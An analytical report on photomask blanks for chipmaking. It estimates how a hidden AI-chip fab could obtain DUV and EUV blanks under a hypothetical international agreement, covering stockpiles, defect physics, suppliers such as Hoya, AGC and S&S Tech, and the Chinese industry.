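Newer chips gain most from storing each number in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which makes calculation faster but less precise. Tom's Hardware describes the formats of the 910 series as good enough for training AI models but "heavy" for running them by modern standards. The 910C reaches about 800 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. Lockwood, who maintains a reference site on supercomputing hardware, lists 547 trillion for the newer Ascend 950DT in 16-bit arithmetic and 1,034 trillion in 8-bit. Epoch AI puts the 950DT's 4-bit speed at about 2,000 trillion.

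The 910C is faster than the 950 in 16-bit work, but it uses far more silicon. Epoch AI gives the 910C two dies of about 665 square millimetres each and the 950 two of about 400. Per square millimetre, the 950DT is about 14 per cent faster in 16-bit arithmetic, and its 8-bit and 4-bit speeds are 2.1 and 4.2 times the 910C's 16-bit speed. A fab that kept the older design would lose little speed on 16-bit training but around three-quarters of its potential speed on work that suits 4-bit numbers. The 910C can also calculate with 8-bit whole numbers, which would narrow the gap for some uses. Part of the 950's advantage comes from a newer SMIC process, so a hidden fab would need new equipment or methods as well as new masks to get all of it.

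The loss against foreign competitors could be greater. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in calculation speed per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times by 2027. If Nvidia's progress continued, a fab that kept printing the Ascend 950 would fall behind by a further factor of 2.5 in a year. An international agreement might slow that progress and so keep the old design useful for longer.

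The state could recover some of the loss by putting more copies of the hidden fab's old die in each package, which would need no new masks for the die itself. It would need a few new masks for the silicon base that wires the dies together, but that base has coarser patterns. Huawei plans to double the performance of its chips in each of the next two generations, and Epoch AI attributes most of the gain to larger dies or more dies per package, since SMIC's next process should add only about 20 per cent to transistor density. The state's software engineers could also write better programs for the chips it already had.

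The need for compatible memory might force a new design sooner than the need for a faster chip would. Each AI die needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it in the package. Epoch AI notes that Huawei's stock of older Samsung memory suits the 910C but not the 950DT. A state that kept one die design would have to keep finding or making the type of memory that die was designed for.

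### Stocks made before an agreement

Chinese companies have shown that they can stock up quickly before a rule takes effect. Epoch AI says they collected more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the American export controls of December 2024. It expects that stock, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, to run out in 2026. Each new processor uses up memory, but masks are reused for batch after batch of wafers, so a couple of hundred could support production for years.

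The state could have a declared mask shop make two copies of every mask before the agreement began. The spares would need careful storage, because Kishkovich and colleagues calculated that about 40 days in an unprotected container could let in enough sulphur dioxide to reach the haze threshold. They recommend a constant flow of very dry air, which any well-equipped fab could supply. Unused spares should keep better than working masks, because haze seldom grows in the dark on a plate that has never been exposed to ultraviolet light.

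Finished masks tie the state to one design and one process. Engineers tune optical proximity correction to a particular scanner, resist and etching recipe, so the hidden fab would have to copy the fab the masks were made for. If its yield were poor and the fix required changing the pattern, it would need new masks.

A stock of blanks would leave more room for mistakes. A good DUV blank costs an estimated $10,000, so 240 would cost about $2.4 million, and the 2,750 needed for five years of regular redesign would cost about $27.5 million. Those 2,750 blanks contain about 0.4 cubic metres of glass and would fit in a small room even with their packaging. The state would also need a mask writer, inspection machines and people who could use them.

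Blanks without resist should keep for years if they stay clean and dry, since they are only glass with a thin coating. Blanks that arrive with resist typically last only months, because the resist changes chemically and no longer responds to the electron beam as expected. A state planning ahead would therefore buy blanks without resist and apply it shortly before writing. Mask shops that make phase-shift masks already have the equipment to do this, because they coat each plate with resist a second time. They would still need fresh resist, but in small quantities.

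These stocks would greatly weaken any system that monitored only new purchases. A fab with a working design, two copies of each mask and some spare blanks might buy no blanks for five years. Inspectors could search older sales records, but 240 blanks would be even harder to spot in them than the 550 a year estimated earlier.

Monitoring new purchases would work better against a state that started late. Such a state would have no proven masks to copy and would need many test chips before it reached a useful yield. In the earlier case, a fab still developing its process used 4,600 blanks in one year, nearly 20 times what the established fab would need in five years.

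## Why do so few companies make EUV mask blanks?

A state that had not stockpiled EUV blanks before an agreement would have to buy or make them, even if its hidden fab used only 67 a year. Only two companies, Hoya and AGC, both Japanese, make them well enough for mass production. Many others have tried, according to *EUV mask technologies* (2024), a paper on the industry that includes a survey of senior managers at seven leading companies.

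EUV mask blanks are difficult to make because their layers must be built without leaving a defect anywhere among them. The layer structure itself is not much of a secret. *The refined EUV mask model* (2019) worked out the layers inside a state-of-the-art blank from how it reflects X-rays and EUV light, and offered the result for use in simulations.

### From glass to mirror

An EUV mask heats up in use, and ordinary fused silica expands by about half a millionth of its length per degree. If a silica mask warmed by one degree, two points 100 millimetres apart would move 50 nanometres further apart, or 12.5 nanometres on the wafer. The scanner can correct for even expansion by changing its magnification slightly, but a mask heats unevenly because its dark areas absorb more light. EUV blanks use a low-expansion glass, usually silica with a little titanium dioxide, that expands about a hundredth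 as much.

Next they polish the plate, which has to be both flat and smooth. EUV light strikes the mask at about 6 degrees from the perpendicular, so an area that is too high reflects its part of the pattern slightly to one side. The shift is the height times the tangent of 6 degrees, or about a tenth of the height. An area 100 nanometres too high would shift the pattern by about 10.5 nanometres on the mask and 2.6 on the wafer. The back has to be flat too, because the scanner pulls it against a flat holder and any unevenness there bends the front. The industry association SEMI sets limits on flatness, defects and thermal behaviour in its P37 standard. Flattening one area tends to roughen it, so the polisher has to alternate between flattening and smoothing.

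The blank maker then puts the plate in a vacuum chamber to build the mirror. In ion-beam deposition, a beam of charged atoms strikes a block of molybdenum or silicon and knocks off atoms, which settle on the plate. The machine switches between the two materials at least 80 times to make 40 pairs of layers. *EUV mask technologies* gives the thicknesses in a pair as about 4.1 and 2.8 nanometres, or 6.9 in total. At that thickness, after allowing for the tilt and refraction, light reflected from one pair travels about one wavelength further than light reflected from the pair above, so the reflections reinforce each other. If every pair were 1 per cent too thick, an error of 0.07 nanometres, which is less than the width of an atom, the mirror would work best at about 13.6 nanometres instead of 13.5 and would reflect less of the scanner's light.

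The ruthenium cap and the tantalum absorber go on top. An absorber 60 nanometres thick casts a shadow about 6 nanometres long on the mask, and a material that absorbs more strongly could be thinner and cast a shorter shadow. *S&S Tech focusing on removing defects on EUV blank mask* (Jang, 2021) reported that the South Korean company S&S Tech was developing such a material alongside its ordinary blanks. Hoya is working on phase-shift blanks for EUV. By the time a newcomer matched today's blanks, leading fabs might have moved on, although a hidden fab could keep using the older kind.

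Finally, the blank maker inspects the plate for defects. DUV light hardly gets past the top few layers of the mirror, so a DUV inspection machine detects defects on the surface but can miss those underneath. EUV light reaches deep into the stack, as it will in the scanner. A good mirror reflects the light in one direction and a defect scatters it, so a machine that collects only the scattered light shows each defect as a bright spot on a dark background.

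### Why a buried defect prints on every wafer

If a speck 2 nanometres high is on the glass when coating begins, the layers above follow its shape and the finished mirror has a low bump. Light reflected from the top of the bump travels 4 nanometres less than the light around it, which is 30 per cent of an EUV wavelength. A bump 3.4 nanometres high would put the light half a wavelength out of step, cancelling some of the light from the surrounding mirror. It would print as a dark spot although nothing there absorbs light. A pit has the same effect because it makes the path longer. On a transparent mask, a 2-nanometre bump in the glass delays 193-nanometre light by only 0.6 per cent of a wavelength, which is harmless.

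A scanner copies the mask at every exposure, so a flaw in the mask appears in the same place each time. If the mask held ten small phone chips, the flaw would spoil one chip in ten. The loss would be greater for large AI chips. A scanner can print at most 26 by 33 millimetres (858 square millimetres) at once, so only one 665-square-millimetre die, like those in Huawei's 910C, fits in each exposure. The flaw would then be in every chip printed from that mask.

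AI chips include spare cores so that faulty ones can be switched off, which could save the chips if the flaw fell inside a core. But the flaw would use up a spare on every chip, leaving fewer to cover random manufacturing defects, so the fab's yield would still fall. A flaw in circuits that all the cores share could ruin every chip.

A mask shop cannot remove a defect buried under 40 pairs of layers without destroying the mirror. Its engineers can sometimes compensate for the dark spot the defect causes by trimming the nearby absorber so that more light reaches the wafer, but the defect remains.

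### Moving the pattern to cover defects

Mask shops can often avoid the problem by placing the pattern so that the absorber covers the defects. The inspection machine records where each defect lies relative to small reference marks on the blank. Software then searches for a small shift or rotation of the whole pattern that puts every defect under absorber, where no light reflects anyway. The mask writer draws the pattern in the shifted position, and the scanner corrects for the offset when it aligns the mask.

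A shop can hide more defects on a darker layer, where the absorber covers more of the area. If the absorber safely covers a fraction p of the area, a random shift of the pattern hides all n defects with probability pⁿ. With K shifts to choose from, the shop can expect K × pⁿ of them to work. The table uses K = 10,000 and lists the largest n for which the shop can expect at least one shift to work.

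| Share of the layer under absorber | Defects the shop can hide |
|---|---|
| 80% | 41 |
| 50% | 13 |
| 20% | 5 |

These figures are too optimistic because they are calculated as if defects were points and shifts were independent. Real defects have some width, and chip patterns repeat, so when one shift fails, the next often fails for the same reason. Still, a layer of small contact holes, which is mostly absorber, can clearly tolerate a much worse blank than a layer that is mostly mirror.

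Hiding defects also helps the blank maker. If coated plates had an average of three defects scattered at random, only 5 per cent would have none (e⁻³), but 92 per cent would have five or fewer. A state that could not make perfect blanks could use its best ones for the bright layers and its worst for the dark ones. It would still have to inspect each plate, because its mask shop would need an accurate map of the defects.

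### Hoya, AGC and the disputed lead

Published estimates agree that the top two companies have over 90 per cent of the EUV blank market, but disagree about which leads. Cailian (2026), in *空白掩膜版供需矛盾凸显*, cites Korean industry estimates of 70 to 75 per cent for Hoya and 20 to 25 per cent for AGC. Valuates Reports gives AGC just over 59 per cent. *AGC Inc*, an unsigned company history on the web, also gives AGC "more than 59%". I would count these last two as one estimate, because the matching figures suggest a shared source.

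The companies' own statements fit better with Hoya leading the market. Hoya's *Review of Operations* describes its share of the mask blank market as "exceptionally high" and calls the company the primary supplier for leading-edge EUV processes. In 2020, AGC was aiming for half of the world market by 2025, according to Indian Chemical News' *AGC to expand EUVL mask blanks production*. AGC presumably had less than half at the time, and the target does not prove that the company reached it.

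Samsung's purchases are stronger evidence. Cailian reports that the South Korean chipmaker will use about 5,500 EUV blanks in 2026. Samsung used to buy four blanks from Hoya for every one from AGC, but quality problems and changed specifications at AGC have since raised Hoya's share of Samsung's orders above 90 per cent. If Samsung accounts for a quarter of world demand, AGC would have to supply about 75 per cent of everyone else's blanks to reach 59 per cent of the world market.

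AGC's sales target of 40 billion yen is further evidence that Hoya has a clear lead, which is much more likely than AGC having 59 per cent of the market. A 59 per cent share would imply a world market of about $450 million, as estimated earlier. At $50,000 each, Samsung's blanks alone would cost $275 million, leaving too little for TSMC. A share of 20 to 25 per cent would imply a market of $1.1 to $1.3 billion.

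Samsung's figure also makes the range of 2,600 to 11,800 blanks estimated for 2024 look low for 2026. If Samsung buys a quarter of the world's blanks, global use is about 22,000 a year, and a hidden fab's 67 would be only 0.3 per cent of that.

Demand is rising because newer processes use more EUV layers. Samsung needs 15 or 16 EUV masks for a chip on its 4-nanometre process, about 20 at 3 nanometres and 25 to 27 at 2 nanometres. It expects its use of blanks to grow by about 25 per cent a year for three years, to roughly 10,700. Hoya has told Samsung that it cannot supply all the extra blanks Samsung has requested for next year, because other chipmakers want more too.

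Hoya plans to open a new plant beside its existing one in Singapore in the fiscal year starting April 2028. The first phase will cost about 42 billion yen ($280 million), and the plant is meant to serve growing demand from existing customers, according to Hoya's *CFO Interview*. AGC has expanded several times at Koriyama in Japan. In November 2018, it announced that it would triple its capacity by 2020. It then added a building that was due to open in 2022, and a later project backed by the Japanese government was meant to raise capacity by about 30 per cent in 2025.

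With supply this tight, suppliers have to decide who gets each blank, and an unknown customer would have trouble getting any.

### A third supplier, six years on

The market for EUV mask blanks is small compared with the cost and time of entering it. A newcomer would spend years developing a product for a handful of customers who already had a supplier they trusted. Hoya deliberately picks such markets, a strategy it calls being a "big fish in a small pond". Its technology division, which includes mask blanks, had an operating margin of 52.5 per cent in the year to March 2026, according to Hoya's *A 10-Minute Synopsis of the Integrated Report 2026* (2026), a level of profit that would normally attract competitors.

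S&S Tech is the closest to becoming a third commercial supplier. It was founded in 2001 and already sold blanks for DUV masks when it began developing EUV ones in 2020. According to S&S Tech's *Investors Relations* (2026), the company settled the structure of its EUV blank by 2022, then spent 2023 and 2024 on controlling defects.

The plan slipped repeatedly. In 2021, the company expected to start mass production in 2024. Digitimes' *Samsung, S&S Tech advance EUV mask localization to reduce reliance* reported a target of the second half of 2025 for passing Samsung's final quality tests, and Tsai and Kuo, in *Samsung will adopt South Korea-made mask blanks to EUV process*, expected Samsung to start using the blanks from the second quarter of 2026. In November 2026, Samsung was still evaluating them. The films' main properties met its requirements, but they still had too many particles.

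Money was not the main obstacle. Asia Business Daily's *S&S Tech Completes "Yongin EUV-dedicated Center"* puts S&S Tech's investment in its new EUV centre near Seoul at about 100 billion won (roughly $70 million). Even Hoya's new plant costs little compared with an advanced fab, which can cost more than $10 billion, so a state that could afford to build a secret fab could also afford a blank factory.

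### The machines that coat and inspect blanks

Blank makers themselves depend on a few machine makers. TheElec, a Korean electronics news site, reported that S&S Tech planned to install ion-beam deposition machines, known for leaving few defects, from the American company Veeco. Jinho Ahn, a professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, told the site that no company could currently make EUV blanks without Veeco's machines. He also said that a majority of Japanese blank makers used them. Both claims can be true only if the other Japanese makers do not make EUV blanks. This is one expert's view, and AGC and Hoya do not publish lists of their equipment that could confirm it.

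Companies other than Veeco sell ion-beam machines for optical coatings, so a state might adapt one to make mask blanks. Getting the layers to the right thickness would probably be easier than keeping particles out, because the machine's own walls and moving parts shed them. S&S Tech needed years to control defects even with Veeco's help.

Japan's Lasertec developed the machines that inspect masks with EUV light. America's KLA offers electron-beam machines, but these examine the pattern on a finished mask and can't replace checking the mirror beneath it. Germany's Zeiss makes a microscope that imitates an EUV scanner to show whether a defect would print. Inspection is a large part of a newcomer's budget. Asia Business Daily's *SNS Tech Invests in Facilities at Yongin Plant for EUV Inspection Equipment* reports that S&S Tech set aside 41.7 billion won (about $30 million) for an investment focused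 on machines to inspect its blanks.

A hidden blank factory could operate with one coating machine and one inspection machine, both of which the state might have bought before the agreement. Even at a yield of only 10 per cent, it would have to coat just 670 plates a year, or fewer than two a day, to get 67 good blanks. But these machines need spare parts and visits from the manufacturer's engineers, and the manufacturer knows where each machine went. An agreement to stop states from making EUV blanks could therefore start with the sales and service records of Veeco and Lasertec.

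The inspection machine is probably easier to do without. A physics laboratory with a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense light, can make its own EUV light and scan blanks slowly. The hidden fab could also make a mask from an uninspected blank, print a few wafers and look for flaws that repeat in every exposure. This would waste many blanks and a lot of mask-writing time. A commercial supplier could not work this way, but a fab that needed only 33 different EUV masks a year might accept the waste.

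### What a newcomer would have to build

A newcomer needs a source of low-expansion glass, a polishing line, an ion-beam coating machine in a very clean room, a way to find buried defects, and equipment to add the cap and absorber. The glass is the easiest of these to obtain, because several countries have long made similar material for telescope mirrors, although a mask needs a cleaner and more uniform piece. The newcomer also needs access to an EUV scanner to learn which defects print on the wafer.

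AGC began researching EUV blanks in 2003 and started production in 2017. Hoya has researched them for nearly 20 years, according to Singapore Business Review's *HOYA dominates mask blank market, expands production to meet growing demand*. Both benefited from the work of Japanese, European and American research consortia, which developed EUV technology in parallel. These times overstate the technical difficulty, because chipmakers did not use EUV for mass production until the late 2010s and nobody would have bought large numbers of blanks sooner.

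S&S Tech's six years are a better guide, but the company had experience with blanks, American coating machines and access to Samsung's fabs for testing. A state cut off from foreign suppliers would lack the machines and, unless it had its own EUV fab, a place to test its blanks. But its blanks would not have to meet Samsung's standards. I would guess that such a state would need six to ten years to match commercial blanks, and perhaps half that to make a few dozen a year that are good enough for the darker layers. A stock of a few hundred blanks could supply it in the meantime.

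The format of EUV masks may also change. In September 2026, TSMC and ASML started an initiative to introduce 12-inch masks, with a pilot line by 2031 and production readiness by 2033. According to Tom's Hardware, the new masks would measure 6 by 12 inches so that a newer kind of EUV scanner could print a large chip in one exposure. Blank makers would have to replace machines built for the square 6-inch plate, which has been standard since the 1990s. An agreement could register every new large-format machine from the start, but the change would also put old 6-inch machines on the second-hand market, and a hidden fab with ordinary EUV scanners would want those.

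### Chinese work on EUV blanks

HK01 reports that EUV blanks are under embargo and have never been sold into mainland China. China has only a few serious blank makers, such as Hunan Shaoguang and Zhongke Zhuoer, and they meet about 2 per cent of its demand for blanks of all grades. No Chinese company is publicly known to have an EUV blank ready for production, though a state programme could keep one secret.

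HK01 gives three reasons why Chinese companies have learned mask making much faster than blank making. A mask shop processes a plate that it buys, while a blank maker has to master the materials, from the glass to the coating. Much of the expertise and equipment belongs to a few Japanese companies that have worked together for decades. Blank makers also have few customers, and after one bad batch these may refuse for months to try a new product. The last obstacle would matter less in a secret programme, because the state could order its fab to keep testing the blanks.

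Chinese optics laboratories, including one at Tongji University in Shanghai, have worked on molybdenum–silicon mirrors for years. EUV mask blanks and the scanner's own mirrors both use this coating, so the experience would help. But the scanner focuses on the mask and copies its defects onto the wafer, while a tiny defect on one of the scanner's mirrors is out of focus and only scatters a little light. A laboratory that could coat a good scanner mirror would still have to learn to make a blank with almost no particles.

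For now, China has little use for EUV blanks because it cannot buy EUV scanners. Dependence on Japan for blanks matters more to South Korea, Taiwan and the United States, whose chipmakers already have the scanners. Japan has EUV scanners and is home to Lasertec and both commercial suppliers of blanks, so a hidden fab there could get its blanks without any shipment crossing a border.

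## Where can a fab without EUV get its blanks?

The more likely kind of hidden fab would not need EUV blanks, because it would print 7-nanometre-class chips with DUV immersion scanners. SMIC was selling chips made this way in 2022. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) that Chinese companies bought close to 90 immersion scanners in 2024. Fabs with these scanners need only transparent blanks, which are much easier to make than the mirrored blanks used for EUV.

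### Which layers need the best blanks

The blank a layer needs depends on how fine its pattern is, however advanced the chip. The top wiring of a 7-nanometre chip is coarse, so a fab can print it from the same cheap blanks it would use for a much older chip.

Those cheap blanks are binary, meaning the film either blocks the light or is absent. The film is usually chromium and only has to be opaque and free of holes.

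A phase-shifting film is harder to make, because its thickness sets how far it delays the light. For a film of refractive index n, a delay of half a wavelength needs a thickness of

d = λ / (2(n − 1)).

Molybdenum silicide has a refractive index of roughly 2.4 at 193 nanometres, so a film must be about 69 nanometres thick to delay the light by 180 degrees. A film 2 per cent too thick adds 3.6 degrees to the delay and lets less light through. Changing the recipe to correct the delay also changes the transmission, so the maker has to tune both together and keep them even across the plate.

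Immersion scanners led to a third type of blank, opaque molybdenum silicide on glass. The finest shapes on an immersion mask are not much wider than a chromium film is thick, so the walls of each shape disturb the light passing between them. A denser material can block the light with a thinner film. Sun and Ao (2026) write in *光伏银浆龙头，拟收购 Blank Mask 资产*, a report for the Chinese broker Tianfeng Securities, that this type ended the use of chromium as a light-blocking film at the leading edge.

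The price of a finished mask gives some idea of what its blank costs. Guanshi Technology (2026), a Nanjing company building a mask factory in Ningbo, listed its planned prices in reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Sun and Ao put production costs at 40 to 50 per cent of a chip mask's price, materials at 50 to 60 per cent of those costs, and blanks at about 90 per cent of materials. A blank would then make up 18 to 27 per cent of the mask's price. The table applies that share to Guanshi's prices, converted at 7.1 yuan to the dollar.

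| Mask type | Chip generations served | Planned mask price | Implied blank price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, laser-written | 350–130 nm | 6,200 yuan | $160–240 |
| Binary, electron-beam-written | 180–65 nm | 16,000 yuan | $400–610 |
| Phase-shifting, 248 nm light | 130–55 nm | 72,800 yuan | $1,800–2,800 |
| Phase-shifting, 193 nm light, dry | 110–28 nm | 210,000 yuan | $5,300–8,000 |
| Phase-shifting, 193 nm light, immersion | 55–28 nm | 260,000 yuan | $6,600–9,900 |

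The blank's true share of a mask's cost is probably lower for the finest masks, because they are so expensive to write and inspect. The earlier estimate of $10,000 for a good DUV blank therefore looks like an upper limit.

The American Enterprise Institute counts more than 80 lithography steps in a 7-nanometre chip. It says a fab without EUV has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. That makes 24 to 48 critical masks in a set of 85, so the earlier assumption that half the set needs advanced blanks is near the top of the range. In the base case of three designs a year, the hidden fab would use about 155 to 310 advanced blanks and 240 to 390 ordinary ones.

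### Hoya, Shin-Etsu and their Korean rivals

Nearly all the 193-nanometre blanks sold in China come from Hoya and Shin-Etsu, a Japanese chemical company, according to HK01. Hoya has more than half of the Chinese market for the coarser 365- and 248-nanometre blanks. South Korea's S&S Tech competes with Hoya in chromium blanks and 248-nanometre phase-shifting blanks, but its 193-nanometre phase-shifting blanks are suitable only down to about the 55-nanometre generation.

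Sun and Ao had said the same thing six months earlier in almost the same words. One probably copied the other, or both copied an older article, so they count as one estimate. Guanshi's reply is better evidence because the company was answering a regulator about its own purchases. It buys its quartz blanks from well-known Japanese and Korean makers, and says its listed Chinese competitors use much the same suppliers. Masks for 28-nanometre chips need a higher grade of blank, which Guanshi buys from the same companies.

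Hoya makes its own synthetic quartz glass, polishes and coats the plates, applies the resist, and runs a mask shop where it can see how its blanks perform. Shin-Etsu also combines glass, resist and coating, and developed its 193- and 248-nanometre blanks alongside the coating machines of ULVAC, another Japanese company. A rival that buys its glass from one company and its machines from another has to learn by trial and error how they affect each other.

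Chinese mask shops also judge other blanks against Hoya's. An engineer who has spent years buying and testing blanks for a leading Chinese mask shop told HK01 that customers want every product matched to Hoya's. A mask shop can reject a new blank that is better in some respects because it would have to change its etching and cleaning recipes to use it. A hidden fab developing a process from scratch could tune it to a domestic blank, but one that copied a declared fab's process would need the same blanks as that fab.

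An adviser to a Japanese materials company told HK01 that the company's head office has become more careful about allocating 193-nanometre blanks to China, and has asked for more detail about the end user on some orders that used to be routine. These questions would do little to expose a declared mask shop that diverts a few hundred plates a year, because its answers would be true for almost everything it buys.

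### How far behind are Chinese makers?

Jia Songtao, product director at the blank maker Zhongke Zhuoer, put Chinese demand at 120,000 blanks a month. He told HK01 that all Chinese makers together can produce 2,000 to 3,000.

The demand figure of 1.44 million blanks a year is consistent with one independent estimate of the market's value. Sun and Ao value China's chip-mask blanks at 3.4 to 5.0 billion yuan a year, which works out to 2,400 to 3,500 yuan (roughly $330 to $490) per blank. A country that buys mostly chromium blanks would pay about that much on average.

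Other comparisons suggest that 120,000 blanks a month is too high. Sun and Ao's range is worth $480 million to $700 million, or about half to nearly three-quarters of the $966 million that Valuates Reports estimates the world spent on non-EUV blanks in 2024. Guanshi's factory is designed to make 12,450 masks a year, or about 1,040 a month. Using 120,000 blanks a month would take about 115 factories of that size, but China has only a little more than fifteen independent mask shops, plus those owned by chipmakers. However, older shops with simpler products may make many more plates each, and Jia may have included plates for coarse uses such as chip packaging.

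The capacity figure is harder to check, but Guanshi's purchases support the idea that Chinese makers supply little of the market. Even if true demand were only a third of Jia's figure, 2,000 to 3,000 blanks would meet 5 to 8 per cent of it.

According to an unnamed executive in the Chinese blank industry cited by HK01, the best Chinese batches of chromium and simple 248-nanometre blanks have three to five times as many defects as Japanese ones, and the gap is about tenfold for 193-nanometre phase-shifting blanks. HK01 reports that the best Japanese blanks have fewer than ten defects of 50 nanometres or larger, and sometimes almost none. The tenfold figure is one person's rounded impression and may be off by a factor of two or three.

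A gap of that size would be less damaging than it would be for EUV. Defects on a transparent blank are mostly in or on the film, where a mask shop can repair them, rather than buried under a mirror. Phase-shifting films are harder to repair because the patch has to transmit and delay the light correctly.

How many Chinese plates would be usable depends on how many defects the shop can handle. If a Japanese plate had one defect on average and a Chinese plate had ten, scattered at random, a shop that could repair or avoid ten defects per plate could use 58 per cent of the Chinese plates. A shop that could handle only five could use 7 per cent, so it would need about 15 plates for each good one. If the averages were three and thirty, neither shop could use more than a tiny fraction of the Chinese plates.

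Real production is less consistent than this calculation assumes. HK01 reports that when a Chinese company makes ten plates in a row, two or three may measure very well while others drift out of specification. A commercial supplier can't operate this way because its customers expect every plate to be the same, but a hidden fab could keep the best quarter and discard the rest. To get 155 to 310 good plates a year, it would have to coat about 620 to 1,240, which is only 2 to 5 per cent of the plates that Chinese makers can now produce. Those makers would first have to be able to produce the right grade, however, and HK01 found Chinese supply still largely absent for opaque molybdenum silicide and for the more durable and more transparent phase-shifting films.

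The price of blanks would not stop the state. HK01 puts a full mask set for a 7-nanometre chip at about $15 million. Even at $10,000 each, 85 blanks would cost $850,000, less than 6 per cent of that.

### A Korean blank business under Chinese ownership

SK Enpulse, a South Korean maker of chip materials, has sold a Chinese company a business that already makes phase-shifting blanks. SK Enpulse drew attention in 2022 by producing high-end blanks in a market where Japanese companies had more than 90 per cent of sales, according to Asia Business Daily's *SKC Solmix Changes Name to SK Enpulse for a New Leap Forward*.

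In September 2025 Changzhou Fusion New Material, a Chinese company that mainly makes silver paste for solar cells, agreed to buy the blank business for 68 billion won, or about $49 million (Tang (2025), in *China's Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material*). An investment firm joined it in the deal. SKC was meanwhile merging its subsidiary SK Enpulse into itself as part of a wider reshuffle. By the end of March 2026 Fusion had paid 298 million yuan, less than the agreed price, and owned 96.88 per cent of the Chinese company that holds the business, now called Lumina Mask (GMT8 Press' *Aggregate Materials* (2026)).

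According to Sun and Ao, the sale covered land, buildings, stock, machines, patents, staff and know-how. The blanks are mainly phase-shifting ones for 248- and 193-nanometre light, including some for immersion lithography. The South Korean memory maker SK Hynix and several Chinese mask shops have approved them for mass production.

The business had sales of only 4.3 million yuan in 2024 and an operating loss of 5.1 million. Fusion paid about 70 times annual sales, which makes sense only as a payment for the technology. If the blanks sold for 13,000 to 70,000 yuan each, the range that the table implies for 248-nanometre and immersion phase-shifting blanks, the business sold 60 to 330 that year. A hidden fab would need 155 to 310 advanced blanks, so a business too small to matter to China's chip industry could be large enough to supply it.

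Fusion told its shareholders in *2025 年年度股东会会议资料* (2026) that it plans to integrate the Korean business this year and make mask materials its second main product, after pastes. The factory is still in South Korea, so the South Korean government could inspect it or restrict its exports. Controlling what Fusion's engineers learn there would be much harder. A second plant, in China, would need its own coating and inspection machines but would start from a recipe that already works.

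### The glass

Mask blanks for 193-nanometre light need extremely pure fused silica, because traces of metal absorb the light and the glass darkens with use. HK01 puts the required purity at 99.9999999 per cent or higher, which allows at most one part per billion of impurities. It puts most Chinese quartz at 99.999 per cent, which allows 10,000 times more impurities, and reports that the main Chinese glassmakers have not reached mass production of semiconductor-grade quartz.

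HK01's claim is too sweeping for semiconductors in general. HK01 names Feilihua, a quartz-glass maker in Hubei, as one of those companies, but Feilihua's *2026年半年度报告* (2026) describes its products as widely used in the semiconductor industry, aerospace and optics. Chip factories use a great deal of quartz glass for parts such as furnace tubes and wafer holders, which can be much less pure than a mask plate. The claim is more plausible for mask-grade glass alone.

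Closing the purity gap also depends less on mining than it may seem, because makers of the purest silica start from a chemical instead of quartz ore. Tom's Hardware's *China strategically slows exports of critical materials used in semiconductor fabrication* explains that optical-fibre manufacturers oxidise silicon tetrachloride, a liquid they can purify beforehand, and deposit the resulting silica. Mask glass is made with similar chemistry, and China's large optical-fibre industry has plenty of experience with it. A mask plate is harder to make than a fibre because it has to be uniform over its whole width, without bubbles or internal stress, and stay clear under millions of laser pulses. Chinese glassmakers would need years to learn this, but they could build on the fibre industry's experience.

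A hidden fab would need very little glass. One blank weighs about 0.32 kilograms, so 550 blanks weigh less than 180 kilograms. Makers of laser windows and precision lenses buy similar glass. Because the glass keeps indefinitely, a state could buy several years' supply as optical material before an agreement took effect, and nobody would record it as a purchase of mask blanks.

The plates then need polishing until their thickness varies by only nanometres. An engineer who had worked for a Japanese materials company told HK01 that many of the settings are unpublished, and that a polisher has to work through about ten thousand plates to get a feel for it.

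### Dependence in both directions

Chinese companies already have some of that skill. Jia told HK01 that Zhongke Zhuoer ships polished plates to Hoya, Shin-Etsu and S&S Tech, and that its work is better than Hoya's by some measures. The comparison with Hoya deserves some doubt, since he has a product to sell. He is less likely to have invented the shipments, because any of the three customers could deny them.

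If the contracts exist, they weaken the glass chokepoint. HK01 describes the work as contract processing, and Chinese glass is not pure enough for the foreign customers' best products, so those customers probably supply at least some of the glass. A polisher that handled 10,000 customer-supplied plates a year and overstated its breakage by 3 percentage points would have 300 plates left over, about as many as the hidden fab needs for its advanced masks. To detect this, the Japanese companies would have to count the broken plates.

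Beijing has its own leverage over quartz, having controlled exports since late 2024. Exporters must name their customer and the intended use before the Ministry of Commerce approves a shipment. Tom's Hardware, citing Nikkei, reports that Taiwanese companies are waiting longer for quartz and germanium products while the ministry reviews them, in what looks like selective pressure on a few industries.

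Quartz and polishing would give China little leverage in a dispute over blanks. China is not the leading producer of high-purity quartz, and the silica in mask plates comes from chemicals that other countries also make. Hoya could take back any polishing it sends to China, at some cost and delay. A Chinese mask shop that lost its Japanese supply would have no other source of the best 193-nanometre blanks today. Japan could therefore cut off supply, but its companies would lose a large market, which may deter Tokyo more than China's quartz would.

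### When Chinese blanks could supply one hidden fab

Chinese makers can probably already supply the ordinary blanks. The hidden fab would use 240 to 390 a year, or 1 to 2 per cent of China's capacity of 24,000 to 36,000. HK01 reports that Chinese companies now make both chromium blanks and 248-nanometre phase-shifting blanks.

The history of EUV blanks gives a rough guide to how fast Chinese makers could improve their advanced blanks. HK01 reports that the industry took a little over ten years to cut defects from hundreds per blank to single figures. A drop from 300 to 5 is about six halvings, or roughly one every two years. At that rate, Chinese makers would need 3.3 halvings, or nearly seven years, to close a tenfold gap with today's Japanese blanks, and would do so in about 2033. A fab that could tolerate three times the Japanese defect level would need only 1.7 halvings, or about three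 and a half years, and could have its blanks around the beginning of 2030.

That date could be off by two years or more in either direction. A Chinese company could move faster because it could partly copy methods that EUV blank makers had to discover, and Fusion has bought a working process. The hidden fab could also skip some commercial delays, such as the six to nine months that Guanshi says a chipmaker normally takes to approve a new mask product. However, the pace of EUV blank development depended on inspection and coating machines that improved together with the blanks, and a Chinese maker that lost access to machines from Lasertec, ULVAC or KLA would move more slowly.

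Meeting national demand would take much longer, because capacity would have to grow 40 to 60 times to reach 120,000 blanks a month. Even if it doubled every eighteen months, that would take eight or nine years, until 2034 or 2035. Forecasts of when China's industry will become self-sufficient in blanks are therefore a poor guide to when a hidden fab could become self-sufficient.

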